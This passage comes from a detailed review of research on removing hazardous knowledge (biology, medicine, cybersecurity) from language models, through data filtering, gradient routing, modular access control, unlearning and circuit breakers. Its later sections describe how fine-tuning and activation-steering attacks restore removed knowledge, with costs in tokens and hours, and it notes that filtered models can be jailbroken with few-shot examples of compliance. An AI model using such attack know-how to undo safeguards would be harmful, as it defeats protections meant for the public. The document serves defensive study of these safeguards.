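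The last step removes more biology than medicine, but it cuts the remaining medicine by 90% and the remaining biology by only a third. A large model might learn biology nearly as well from 30 million tokens as from 45 million, but would struggle to learn medicine from one million. Rathi and Radford found something like this when they varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. At large enough scale, aggressive filtering brought models closer to the goal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else, though it also made them somewhat worse at everything.

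Token filtering gave a better tradeoff than document filtering at every threshold. In models with 521 million parameters, it could match document filtering's loss on medicine while harming performance on biology less.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective. A developer who discovers a dangerous subject halfway through a training run can't get the same effect by filtering only the second half.

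### Mislabelled text

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped a random share r of the classifier's labels, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. A label ends up wrong if it was right and flipped, or wrong and left alone. With 5% of labels flipped, the error rate is

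0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.95 ≈ 14.9%.

Small increases in the error rate made the filter considerably less effective. Once the rate was high, further errors made less difference, presumably because the filter was already letting through so much of the text it was meant to remove.

Random flips simplify the problem, because real classifiers tend to fail on particular kinds of text. EleutherAI, for instance, trained its classifier only on English and suspects this is why it wrongly removed translation exercises. A classifier that missed most hazardous text in another language could leave behind a coherent body of knowledge, which should be easier to learn from than the same number of tokens scattered at random.

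A lower threshold can partly compensate for a poor classifier, with the drawback already described. Token labels may also not need to be very accurate. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, so that every word in a medical article counted as medical, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse.

In another test, a very weak classifier supplied the labels for training a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when it classified tokens, but not when it classified documents. Training a token classifier this way would help with a new hazard, for which a developer may have only a few rough labels and no equivalent of the 24,453 papers.

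### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

As the botulism answer shows, a model that doesn't know a subject may still respond with confident nonsense. A developer would usually prefer a refusal, but the model might need to know something about nerve agents to recognise a question about them and refuse it.

Studies of toxic text support this worry. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) filtered unsafe web pages, rewrote some in a safer form and added examples of refusals to the pretraining text. According to EleutherAI's summary of that paper and a separate study by Li and colleagues, models that had seen less harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models that had seen all of it.

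EleutherAI ran its own attacks on two of the project's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was much more likely than the other to comply with a harmful request when the prompt began with examples of an assistant complying. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, at least with one method. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

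| Method | Health questions | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced | Refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Medical tokens masked | Refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model | Answered normally |
| Medical documents removed | Refused only a little more often than ordinary requests | Refused very often |

Only token replacement made refusal training more effective. Document filtering, the method EleutherAI and Anthropic used, produced a model that hardly distinguished the questions it should refuse from those it should answer. This is a bad sign for document filters, but it comes from a single small model, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on EleutherAI's models.

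Rathi and Radford think refusal is easier for the token-filtered model to learn because medical words are almost new to it, so it can refuse whenever a question contains words it has barely seen. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because insults mostly use ordinary words. Their explanation fits another result. The filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both fields could not easily teach the model to refuse questions about one and attempt questions about the other.

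If the explanation is right, the model might also refuse harmless questions about other things it has rarely seen, such as an obscure board game. The ordinary requests in the test probably covered subjects too familiar to reveal this.

EleutherAI suggests that the two sets of findings are compatible. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so a developer can remove it by filtering out those documents. But a tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts and can arise from almost any text.

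In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee filtered fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, to try to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples by how much each seemed to encourage a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model still used it after they removed 10% of the data. The model also kept writing in bold after they removed every bold marker from the training text.

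Rosser and Lee think that the model had acquired most of these habits in mid-training and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-style data brought them out. Their experiment used a shortened form of fine-tuning, so a full run might give different results.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples most closely linked to it made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to a training set made up only of coding problems brought refusals back. A developer who applies a subject filter to the post-training data as well may therefore delete the examples that would have taught the model to refuse, since an example in which an assistant declines to explain how to culture a pathogen contains words on the blocklist.

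## Isolating, suppressing or unlearning a subject instead

A subject filter has to find the target text before training starts, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Filtering also gives every user, including virologists, the same model that lacks knowledge of the subject. During pretraining, a developer can instead confine the subject to one part of the network and delete that part later, or repeatedly adjust the model to suppress the subject. After training, a developer can use unlearning, which changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material.

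All of these methods modify the ordinary training update. If θ is the model's parameters, ℓ(x) its loss on a text x and η the size of a step, training repeats

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(x).

The gradient ∇ℓ(x) shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Subtracting it lowers the loss.

### Keeping a subject in one part of the network

Gradient routing splits the parameters into a part to keep, K, and a removable part, R. When training reaches a text labelled as belonging to the target domain, only R learns from it:

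K ← K

R ← R − η∇ℓ(x)

The whole network still helps predict the text, so R can use the grammar and general knowledge in K. After training, the developer deletes R.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tried to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They targeted any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering out the labelled ones did. With half of them labelled, the increase was about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering, according to the online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text. A reply to the essay argues that leading developers will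 care most about this damage, and that filtering doesn't cause it.

Routing can beat filtering with the same incomplete labels because R limits what K learns from unlabelled stories. Suppose R has learned from labelled stories that "tall" often comes before "pine". When an unlabelled forest story contains the phrase, R already predicts it well, so the error is small and K has little to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. A filtered model has no part like R, so the whole network learns the phrase from the same story.

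In another test, they routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that a 303-million-parameter model passes from layer to layer. After training, that number was also closely linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Absorption seems to require the removable part to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. In DEMix, an older method that switches between separate modules for each kind of text, the general module processed the unlabelled forest stories alone and learned from them.

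Deleting part of a network to remove a subject can also do a lot of damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then had to train the model on web text for 32 steps to repair it.

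### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking, a later version of gradient routing, prepares the model for the deletion. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, divide the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Parts active during prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | K and R | R |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | K and R | K and R |
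| Labelled as safe to keep | K | K |

The third group trains the model to work without R. The method also calculates every gradient normally and discards those for K only at the end. The original method interrupted the calculation partway, which disturbed the gradients of other parameters.

To measure how much unlabelled text still teaches K, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens:

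965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

For a filter, this leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a direct comparison of gradients, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed R, as the absorption explanation predicts. But the researchers chose the unlabelled text at random, and a real classifier might miss a whole type of document that R has never learned to handle.

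Their second experiment used Wikipedia's topic labels to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, from a model with 254 million parameters. In each layer, R was only one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one.

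General performance fell to that of an ordinary model with 5% or 6% less training. The models were too small for meaningful scores on WMDP-Bio, so these results show only that the model predicts biology text badly.

### One model for users with different permissions

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, has a separate removable part for each subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small groups of neurons, or modules, alongside the main neurons in every layer. With four subjects, the output of these neurons is

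core(h) + m₁A₁(h) + m₂A₂(h) + m₃A₃(h) + m₄A₄(h),

where h is the layer's input, each A is a module and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, and the core learns with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but isolates the subject less. In the main experiment it was one half. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

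In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. They scored performance as the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.6 matches an ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

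By this measure, GRAM came close to five separately filtered models, one trained on none of the four domains and four trained on one each, while using the compute of a single training run. Its advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers removed half of the labels. GRAM then scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower means better removal. A model that scores 0.60 is still far from totally ignorant of those subjects, though part of the score reflects the general English that any text contains.

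Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and its performance on deleted subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as size increased. The researchers caution that larger models still did better on the deleted subjects than smaller ones. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the virology it was meant to keep did not fit the trend.

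A company could use one such model to serve users with different permissions. It could switch on the virology module for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, so other users could not reach it with a jailbreak. Four modules allow 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model. An alternative that looks cheaper is to train one filtered model and add a small LoRA add-on for each subject. This worked about as well with one add-on at a time, but the model got worse when several were active together.

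Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how post-training would affect the separation. The cybersecurity domain consisted of research papers, so the experiment shows that GRAM can isolate what a model learns from those papers. It doesn't show that a developer could switch off the skill of finding bugs, which a model can also learn from the ordinary code in the core.

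### A removable part for every article

GRAM's modules cover subjects that the developer chose in advance. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give every source its own removable neurons, so that the developer can decide later which ones to switch off. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article's title determined which 100 of the 8,000 were active while the model read it. Two articles therefore share an average of

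100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons from the pool.

Facts found in many articles tend to end up in the shared neurons, since those are always active. A fact found in only one article is easier to store in that article's own neurons, which few other articles change during training. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts that only that article contained and kept the ones it shared with others. Retraining without the article had much the same effect.

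This method could suit a takedown request for a single document. It would work less well for a phone number that appears on a hundred pages, because the number may then be stored in the shared neurons. The software also has to choose which source's neurons to activate for each question, but in the main tests the researchers supplied the right article.

### Pushing the model away during pretraining

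DETER, a method from November 2026, starts with a filter and adds training in the opposite direction. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Rathi and Radford used, up to 20% of its tokens. They kept the most medical quarter of the removed text for a different purpose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that raises the loss on some of it:

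θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(x).

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting x, and the multiplier c, usually 5, sets how strong this effect is. Ordinary training then continues and can repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

The table shows how four methods changed the loss of a model with about 1 billion parameters, compared with no filtering. For the two sets of exam questions, it gives the loss on the correct answer.

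| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU (an unlearning method) | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Document filtering with DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER raised the medical loss much more than filtering alone did, while harming biology performance only slightly more. RMU raised the medical loss further but did nearly twice as much damage to biology performance.

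As with token filtering, a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model has less knowledge. A model trained without medical text spreads probability over many possible answers. One trained to avoid the right answer can give it a far lower probability than that, and may have to recognise the subject to do so. This is less of a concern for DETER than for unlearning, because the filter has already removed most of the medical text.

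Training programs keep running averages of recent gradients to steady each step, and DETER keeps separate averages for its two kinds of step. In a small model, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 when the averages were shared and by 0.57 when they were separate. Classifier mistakes matter more than in ordinary filtering. If the classifier wrongly puts a page about plant cells among the most medical documents, the model loses that page and may also be trained against it.

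### Raising the loss after training

Gradient ascent uses the same plus sign on a finished model. The developer collects examples of the target domain and raises the loss on them. Loss has no upper limit, so the updates can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped giving correct answers. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds text that the model should keep and minimises

L = −L(target text) + L(retained text).

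Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on target text, so the training has a defined endpoint.

With these methods, it is hard to remove some facts without losing closely related ones. When Ghosal and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove one Wikipedia article from a model, the model lost facts in similar articles at about the same rate as facts found only in the target article.

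### Scrambling the activations

RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. If h(x) is the activations of the model being changed at one layer, and h₀(x) those of the original, RMU minimises

L = ‖h(target) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retained) − h₀(retained)‖².

The first term pushes the activations for target text towards a random direction u, scaled by a factor c, so later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

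Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced both the approach and the test in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In an early version, called CUT, they calculated the direction instead of choosing it at random. They gave the model the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", subtracted the expert activations from the novice activations, and pushed the model in the resulting direction. The table gives the scores for that version, where 25% is the score expected from guessing.

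| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Those are large drops for a method that updates only three layers. Older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, and one lost 13 points on MMLU but only 6 on WMDP-Bio. Although the new method's MMLU average fell only slightly, its scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security while holding up in college biology and computer science, so the model also lost introductory material that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the material to retain, which gave the method little guidance on how to separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge in the same field.

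*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method that beats RMU on both WMDP tests, with slightly higher MMLU scores, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Yi-34B.

### Breaking off a harmful answer

Circuit breaking is a relative of RMU that targets harmful answers instead of a subject. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collected examples of such answers and trained the model so that its activations on them no longer resemble the original ones. The loss is

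L = a·max(0, cos(h(harmful), h₀(harmful))) + b·‖h(retained) − h₀(retained)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training gradually shifts weight from a to b, so it disrupts harmful answers first and then puts more emphasis on preserving everything else. If the model later starts to write a harmful answer, the altered activations should make the text incoherent.

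Without an attack, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 57.8% to 4.9% for a Mistral model and from 12.4% to 1.2% for a Llama model. Both models scored almost the same as before on conversation and general ability. Because the method responds to the answer as it is written, a developer doesn't need to predict every wording of a request. But the tests measured what the models wrote, and a model can stop writing about nerve agents while keeping all its knowledge of chemistry.

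### The same answers from different weights

Unlearning can change a model's behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, as a made-up example with two parameters shows. Suppose a model's score for the correct answer is g × k, where k stores a fact and g controls whether the model uses it. If g = 1 and k = 5, the score is 5. Unlearning could reduce the score to 0 by setting k to 0, which destroys the fact, or by setting g to 0, which leaves it in place. Testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal which had happened, but in the second case setting g back to 1 would restore the score to 5.

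Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this on real networks. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. This is about the best that unlearning through a model's outputs could do. Yet the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained to copy the same predictions and differing from the bilingual one only in that it started from random weights, also learned Korean slowly.

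Li and colleagues had reason to think their method did more than change the model's outputs. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. But the method scrambles those activations and leaves all but three layers unchanged, so the classifiers could fail even if the knowledge remains in the weights. *LACUNA* (2026) offers a more direct check for personal data. Its test models store invented people's details in known parameters, so a tester can see whether an unlearning method changes the right ones.

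### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues used their finding to develop a method in which a developer first makes a model unlearn a subject by any ordinary means, then trains a new model from random parameters to copy the first model's predictions. Companies already use this second step, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model learns to behave like the first but has no stored knowledge of Korean for later training to reactivate.

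How well distillation works depends on the unlearning method used first. In a test that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, MaxEnt left a model that solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. RMU left one that solved 62% and 6.8%, and distilling that model worked less well.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

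θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN.

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model it replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. The damaged model is then trained to copy the undamaged one. More damage removes more hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair. The strongest settings used 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining on filtered data. They used labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text, or about 200,000 of the 2 billion tokens in the language experiment.

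On a standard 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

### Moving a subject out of a finished model

REX, described in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026), adds removable parts to a model that is already trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. REX finds the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, copies them, and weakens the originals. During further training, much as in gradient routing, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to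 clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. The developer can also keep the complete model for authorised users. REX was about as good at removal as the best of nine unlearning methods, so its main potential advantage is its durability under later training.

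### What each method asks of a developer

| Method | What needs labels | When to choose the target | Main cost | Version with the subject intact | Target found after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | All pretraining text | Before pretraining | One training run per version | Needs a separate run | Retrain |
| Selective Gradient Masking, GRAM | As much target text as possible, with some gaps tolerated | Before pretraining | 5–6% more computation for masking; extra neurons for GRAM | Keep the removable part | Retrain |
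| DETER | All pretraining text, plus clear examples of the target | Before pretraining | About one extra step in 50 | Needs a separate run | Retrain |
| RMU, circuit breaking | A sample of target text or harmful answers | Any time after training | A short fine-tuning run | Keep the original weights | Yes |
| Unlearning, then distillation | A sample of target text | Any time after training | Up to most of a new training run | Keep the original weights | Yes |
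| REX | A sample of target text | Any time after training | Further training; needs a mixture-of-experts model | Keep the removable experts | Yes |

Labelling takes more work than it appears from the table. Isolation can work when some labels are missing, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the subject, such as whether a paper on vaccine design counts as dangerous. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate the target subject from what the developer wants to keep when the two overlap heavily.

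Whether unlearning seems to need much compute depends on the comparison. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as compute-intensive because it has to calculate gradients over both sets of text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls it efficient because it changes so little of the model. RMU certainly takes much less compute than a new pretraining run on trillions of tokens.

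The best argument for unlearning is that it can change a model that has already been trained. If a developer learns a month after release that a laboratory technique is more dangerous than anyone had thought, filtering, GRAM and DETER can help only with the next model. RMU can change the current one as soon as the developer has collected some papers on the technique and some other text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Li and colleagues add that a company can repeat the process whenever a customer's fine-tuning puts hazardous knowledge back into a hosted model, and can give approved researchers the original version. A company that has published its weights can't change the copies other people have downloaded.

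## How much further training brings the knowledge back

The developer of an open-weight model can't stop others from restoring removed knowledge through further training, but the removal method affects how much text and computing power they need. Researchers measure the difference by doing this training themselves.

### What a fine-tuning test measures

Researchers continue training the filtered model on text from the target domain and check at intervals how much of the subject it has learned. They usually compare it with a baseline model trained in the same way on all of the text. Some train until the filtered model matches this baseline and report how many tokens that took. Others fix the amount of text in advance and report how close the model came.

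Token counts from different studies are hard to compare, partly because batch sizes differ. Training adjusts the parameters only once per batch, so an attack with large batches uses a lot of text even if the model needs only a few adjustments. EleutherAI used batches of about 30,000 tokens, while Shilov and colleagues used batches of 520,000, half of them from the target domain.

The tester also has to choose how big to make each adjustment. A poor choice makes the attack fail and the defence look strong, so Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all tried several sizes and reported the one that worked best for the attacker.

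A model that never saw the subject will also learn it from the attack text. Lee and colleagues therefore attack such a model, which they call an oracle, alongside the ones they are testing. In their Korean experiment, it was the model trained on English alone. An unlearned model that recovers no faster than the oracle has little hidden knowledge left. Where P is a model's performance on the target domain after the attack, they calculate

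robustness = (P(method) − P(unlearning alone)) / (P(filtering) − P(unlearning alone)).

Suppose that after the attack an unlearned model solves 60% of multiplication problems, a filtered model 20% and a third model 30%. The third model's robustness is (30 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.75, which places it three-quarters of the way from the unlearned model to the filtered one.

### 300 million tokens of biology

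EleutherAI attacked its 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them further on the same 24,453 papers it had used to build its blocklist. Each attack went through the papers twice, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before any attack.

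EleutherAI applied circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model, and it withstood much less further training than filtering did. EleutherAI reports that filtering withstands more than ten times as much training as such methods. Most earlier defences had failed within a few hundred training steps.

Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, presumably because the articles did not contain the missing knowledge.

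Another attack altered the model's activations while it read a question, without changing its weights. The researchers tuned the alterations on 32 practice questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but it did not work when the answer options were hidden. EleutherAI suspects that the alterations brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this attack better.

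The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors and added the results to the mid-training text. The models seemed to learn the real biology slightly more slowly under attack, but many started with higher scores than models trained with filtering alone. EleutherAI thinks the fake papers may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

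Whether 10,000 steps is a lot depends on what limits the attacker. EleutherAI points out that someone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and papers on real weapons would be harder to find than the fairly harmless ones in those datasets. But that sum also paid for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and nobody knows how a dataset's cost relates to how well a model learns from it. No defence EleutherAI tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant abstract in the prompt.

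### How quickly unlearning comes undone

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on models with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed in further training before it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million |
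| Weak filter (biology articles removed) | 85 million |
| Strict filter (neighbouring subjects removed too) | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The original training text contained about

0.037 × 3.7 billion ≈ 137 million

tokens of biology. To undo the weak filter, the attacker had to supply about 62% as much biology as the filter had taken out, which is close to teaching the subject again. To undo RMU, less than 10% was enough. Selective Gradient Masking, which confines the subject to a removable part of the network, did as well as the strict filter. Some of its apparent strength may come from the model being slightly worse at everything, because an undertrained model with the weak filter relearned biology at about the same pace in the later stages of the attack.

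Rathi and Radford also found that filtering outlasts RMU, but for document filtering the margin was small. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each had caught up with the unfiltered model. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The multiple was 3 for masking medical tokens and 13 for replacing them with a placeholder. (The paper's summary rounds this to ten.)

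Before the attack, the RMU model was by far the worst at predicting medical text, with about three times the loss of the model trained with token replacement. Most of that difference disappeared within a few training steps. A high loss on the target domain therefore doesn't show that a defence will last.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that a larger rise in loss did not make recovery slower. Their method, DETER, interrupts pretraining with steps that make the model worse at medical text. A small model's loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 when it used one set of running averages for both these steps and the ordinary ones, but by only 0.47 when it used separate sets. Both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to recover as a model with filtering alone.

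Roland and colleagues tested GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module, against a smaller attack. They trained every model on the same 512 passages from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and kept the version with the lowest loss. At 800 million parameters, GRAM and filtering both resisted the attack well. A model that had unlearned the subject with MaxEnt recovered almost to the level of a model trained on all the data. The researchers describe their attacker as limited and expect even filtered models to recover partly if the attacker has much more text.

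Lee and colleagues tried to restore the removed skills to their 100-million-parameter models with up to 500 steps of further training. Models that had been through unlearning alone quickly regained what they had lost, either Korean or multiplication and division. When the researchers copied an unlearned model's behaviour into a fresh network, the new network relearned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. Two other methods designed to resist relearning, one based on flatter regions of the loss and one on noisy activations, had lost much of their effect by step 500.

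The version of the method that uses less computation damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. With this version, resistance to relearning Korean rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for repair. For arithmetic, it rose faster at first. The method also slowed Gemma 2 2B's relearning of dual-use biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of attack. But there is no version of Gemma trained without those subjects, so we can't tell how close the method came to matching a model that never learned them.

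### 100,000 tokens of medicine

Filtering looks much more fragile in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. They trained models of four sizes and counted how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
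|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, an attacker needed about 20 times as much further training to recover medical knowledge from the DETER model as from the document-filtered one. During the attack, the DETER model's medical loss fell gradually, while the RMU model's dropped steeply at the start.

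Even so, 2.09 million tokens is very little. At the speed of EleutherAI's attack, which was on a model nearly seven times as large, working through them would take

17 hours × 2.09 / 305 ≈ 7 minutes.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column shows the combined effect of the two methods. RMU added about 50% to the filter's resistance at this size, but this doesn't show that unlearning is more durable than filtering. In the studies that compared the two methods separately, RMU was easier to undo.

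When DETER starts early, it also works better in larger models. In the 521-million-parameter model, the attack needed 16 times as much training as with filtering alone when suppression began after 60% of pretraining, and 13.5 times as much when it ran from the start. However, the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi think that a model early in training may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so suppressing one also harms the others, and that larger models separate them sooner.

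### Why filtering looks durable in one study and fragile in the other

EleutherAI's filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens of further training, while Glarou and Jaggi's caught up after 100,000. EleutherAI used about that many tokens in three or four of its 10,000 training steps.

The most likely reason is that the two tests measured different things. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts, such as which type of viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The loss on PubMed papers is averaged over all tokens, most of which are ordinary scientific English, section headings, statistics and references. Glarou and Jaggi's models were trained on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered one had probably not learned the style of journal articles well. A short attack could teach a model how such articles are written before it learned much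 medicine.

For example, a made-up passage of 100 tokens has 10 that depend on medical facts and 90 that do not.

| Model | Loss on ordinary tokens | Loss on factual tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.00 | 7.00 | 2.50 |
| Filtered | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.60 |
| Filtered, after a short attack | 1.85 | 8.00 | 2.47 |

By the average, the filtered model has overtaken the unfiltered one, although it has not learned a single fact.

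Two other studies support this explanation. Both also measured loss, but they trained their models on text in the same style as the test. Roland and colleagues included general research papers in the main training text, prepared the same way as the specialist ones, so that a difference in loss would reflect the subject and not the formatting. Their filtered model withstood further training on half a million tokens, five times the amount that undid Glarou and Jaggi's filter. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, and their filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens to recover. Neither team set out to test this explanation, though, and part of the gap for Shilov and colleagues must come from their larger batches.

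Glarou and Jaggi's own results point the same way. They continued the attack on the DETER model to 0.08% of its pretraining, or about 17 million tokens. By then it had long since matched the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, but on medical exam questions it was still behind the model with filtering alone. (Its lead over token filtering on those questions had gone.)

Several other differences favoured EleutherAI's filter. EleutherAI trained its models on 550 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi used for their largest model, so its unfiltered model had probably learned more that an attacker would have to restore to the filtered ones. EleutherAI also tailored its blocklist to the test. Medicine is a broader target, so Glarou and Jaggi's document filter probably left more scattered sentences about it in the training text, which would reduce how much a filtered model had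 to relearn.

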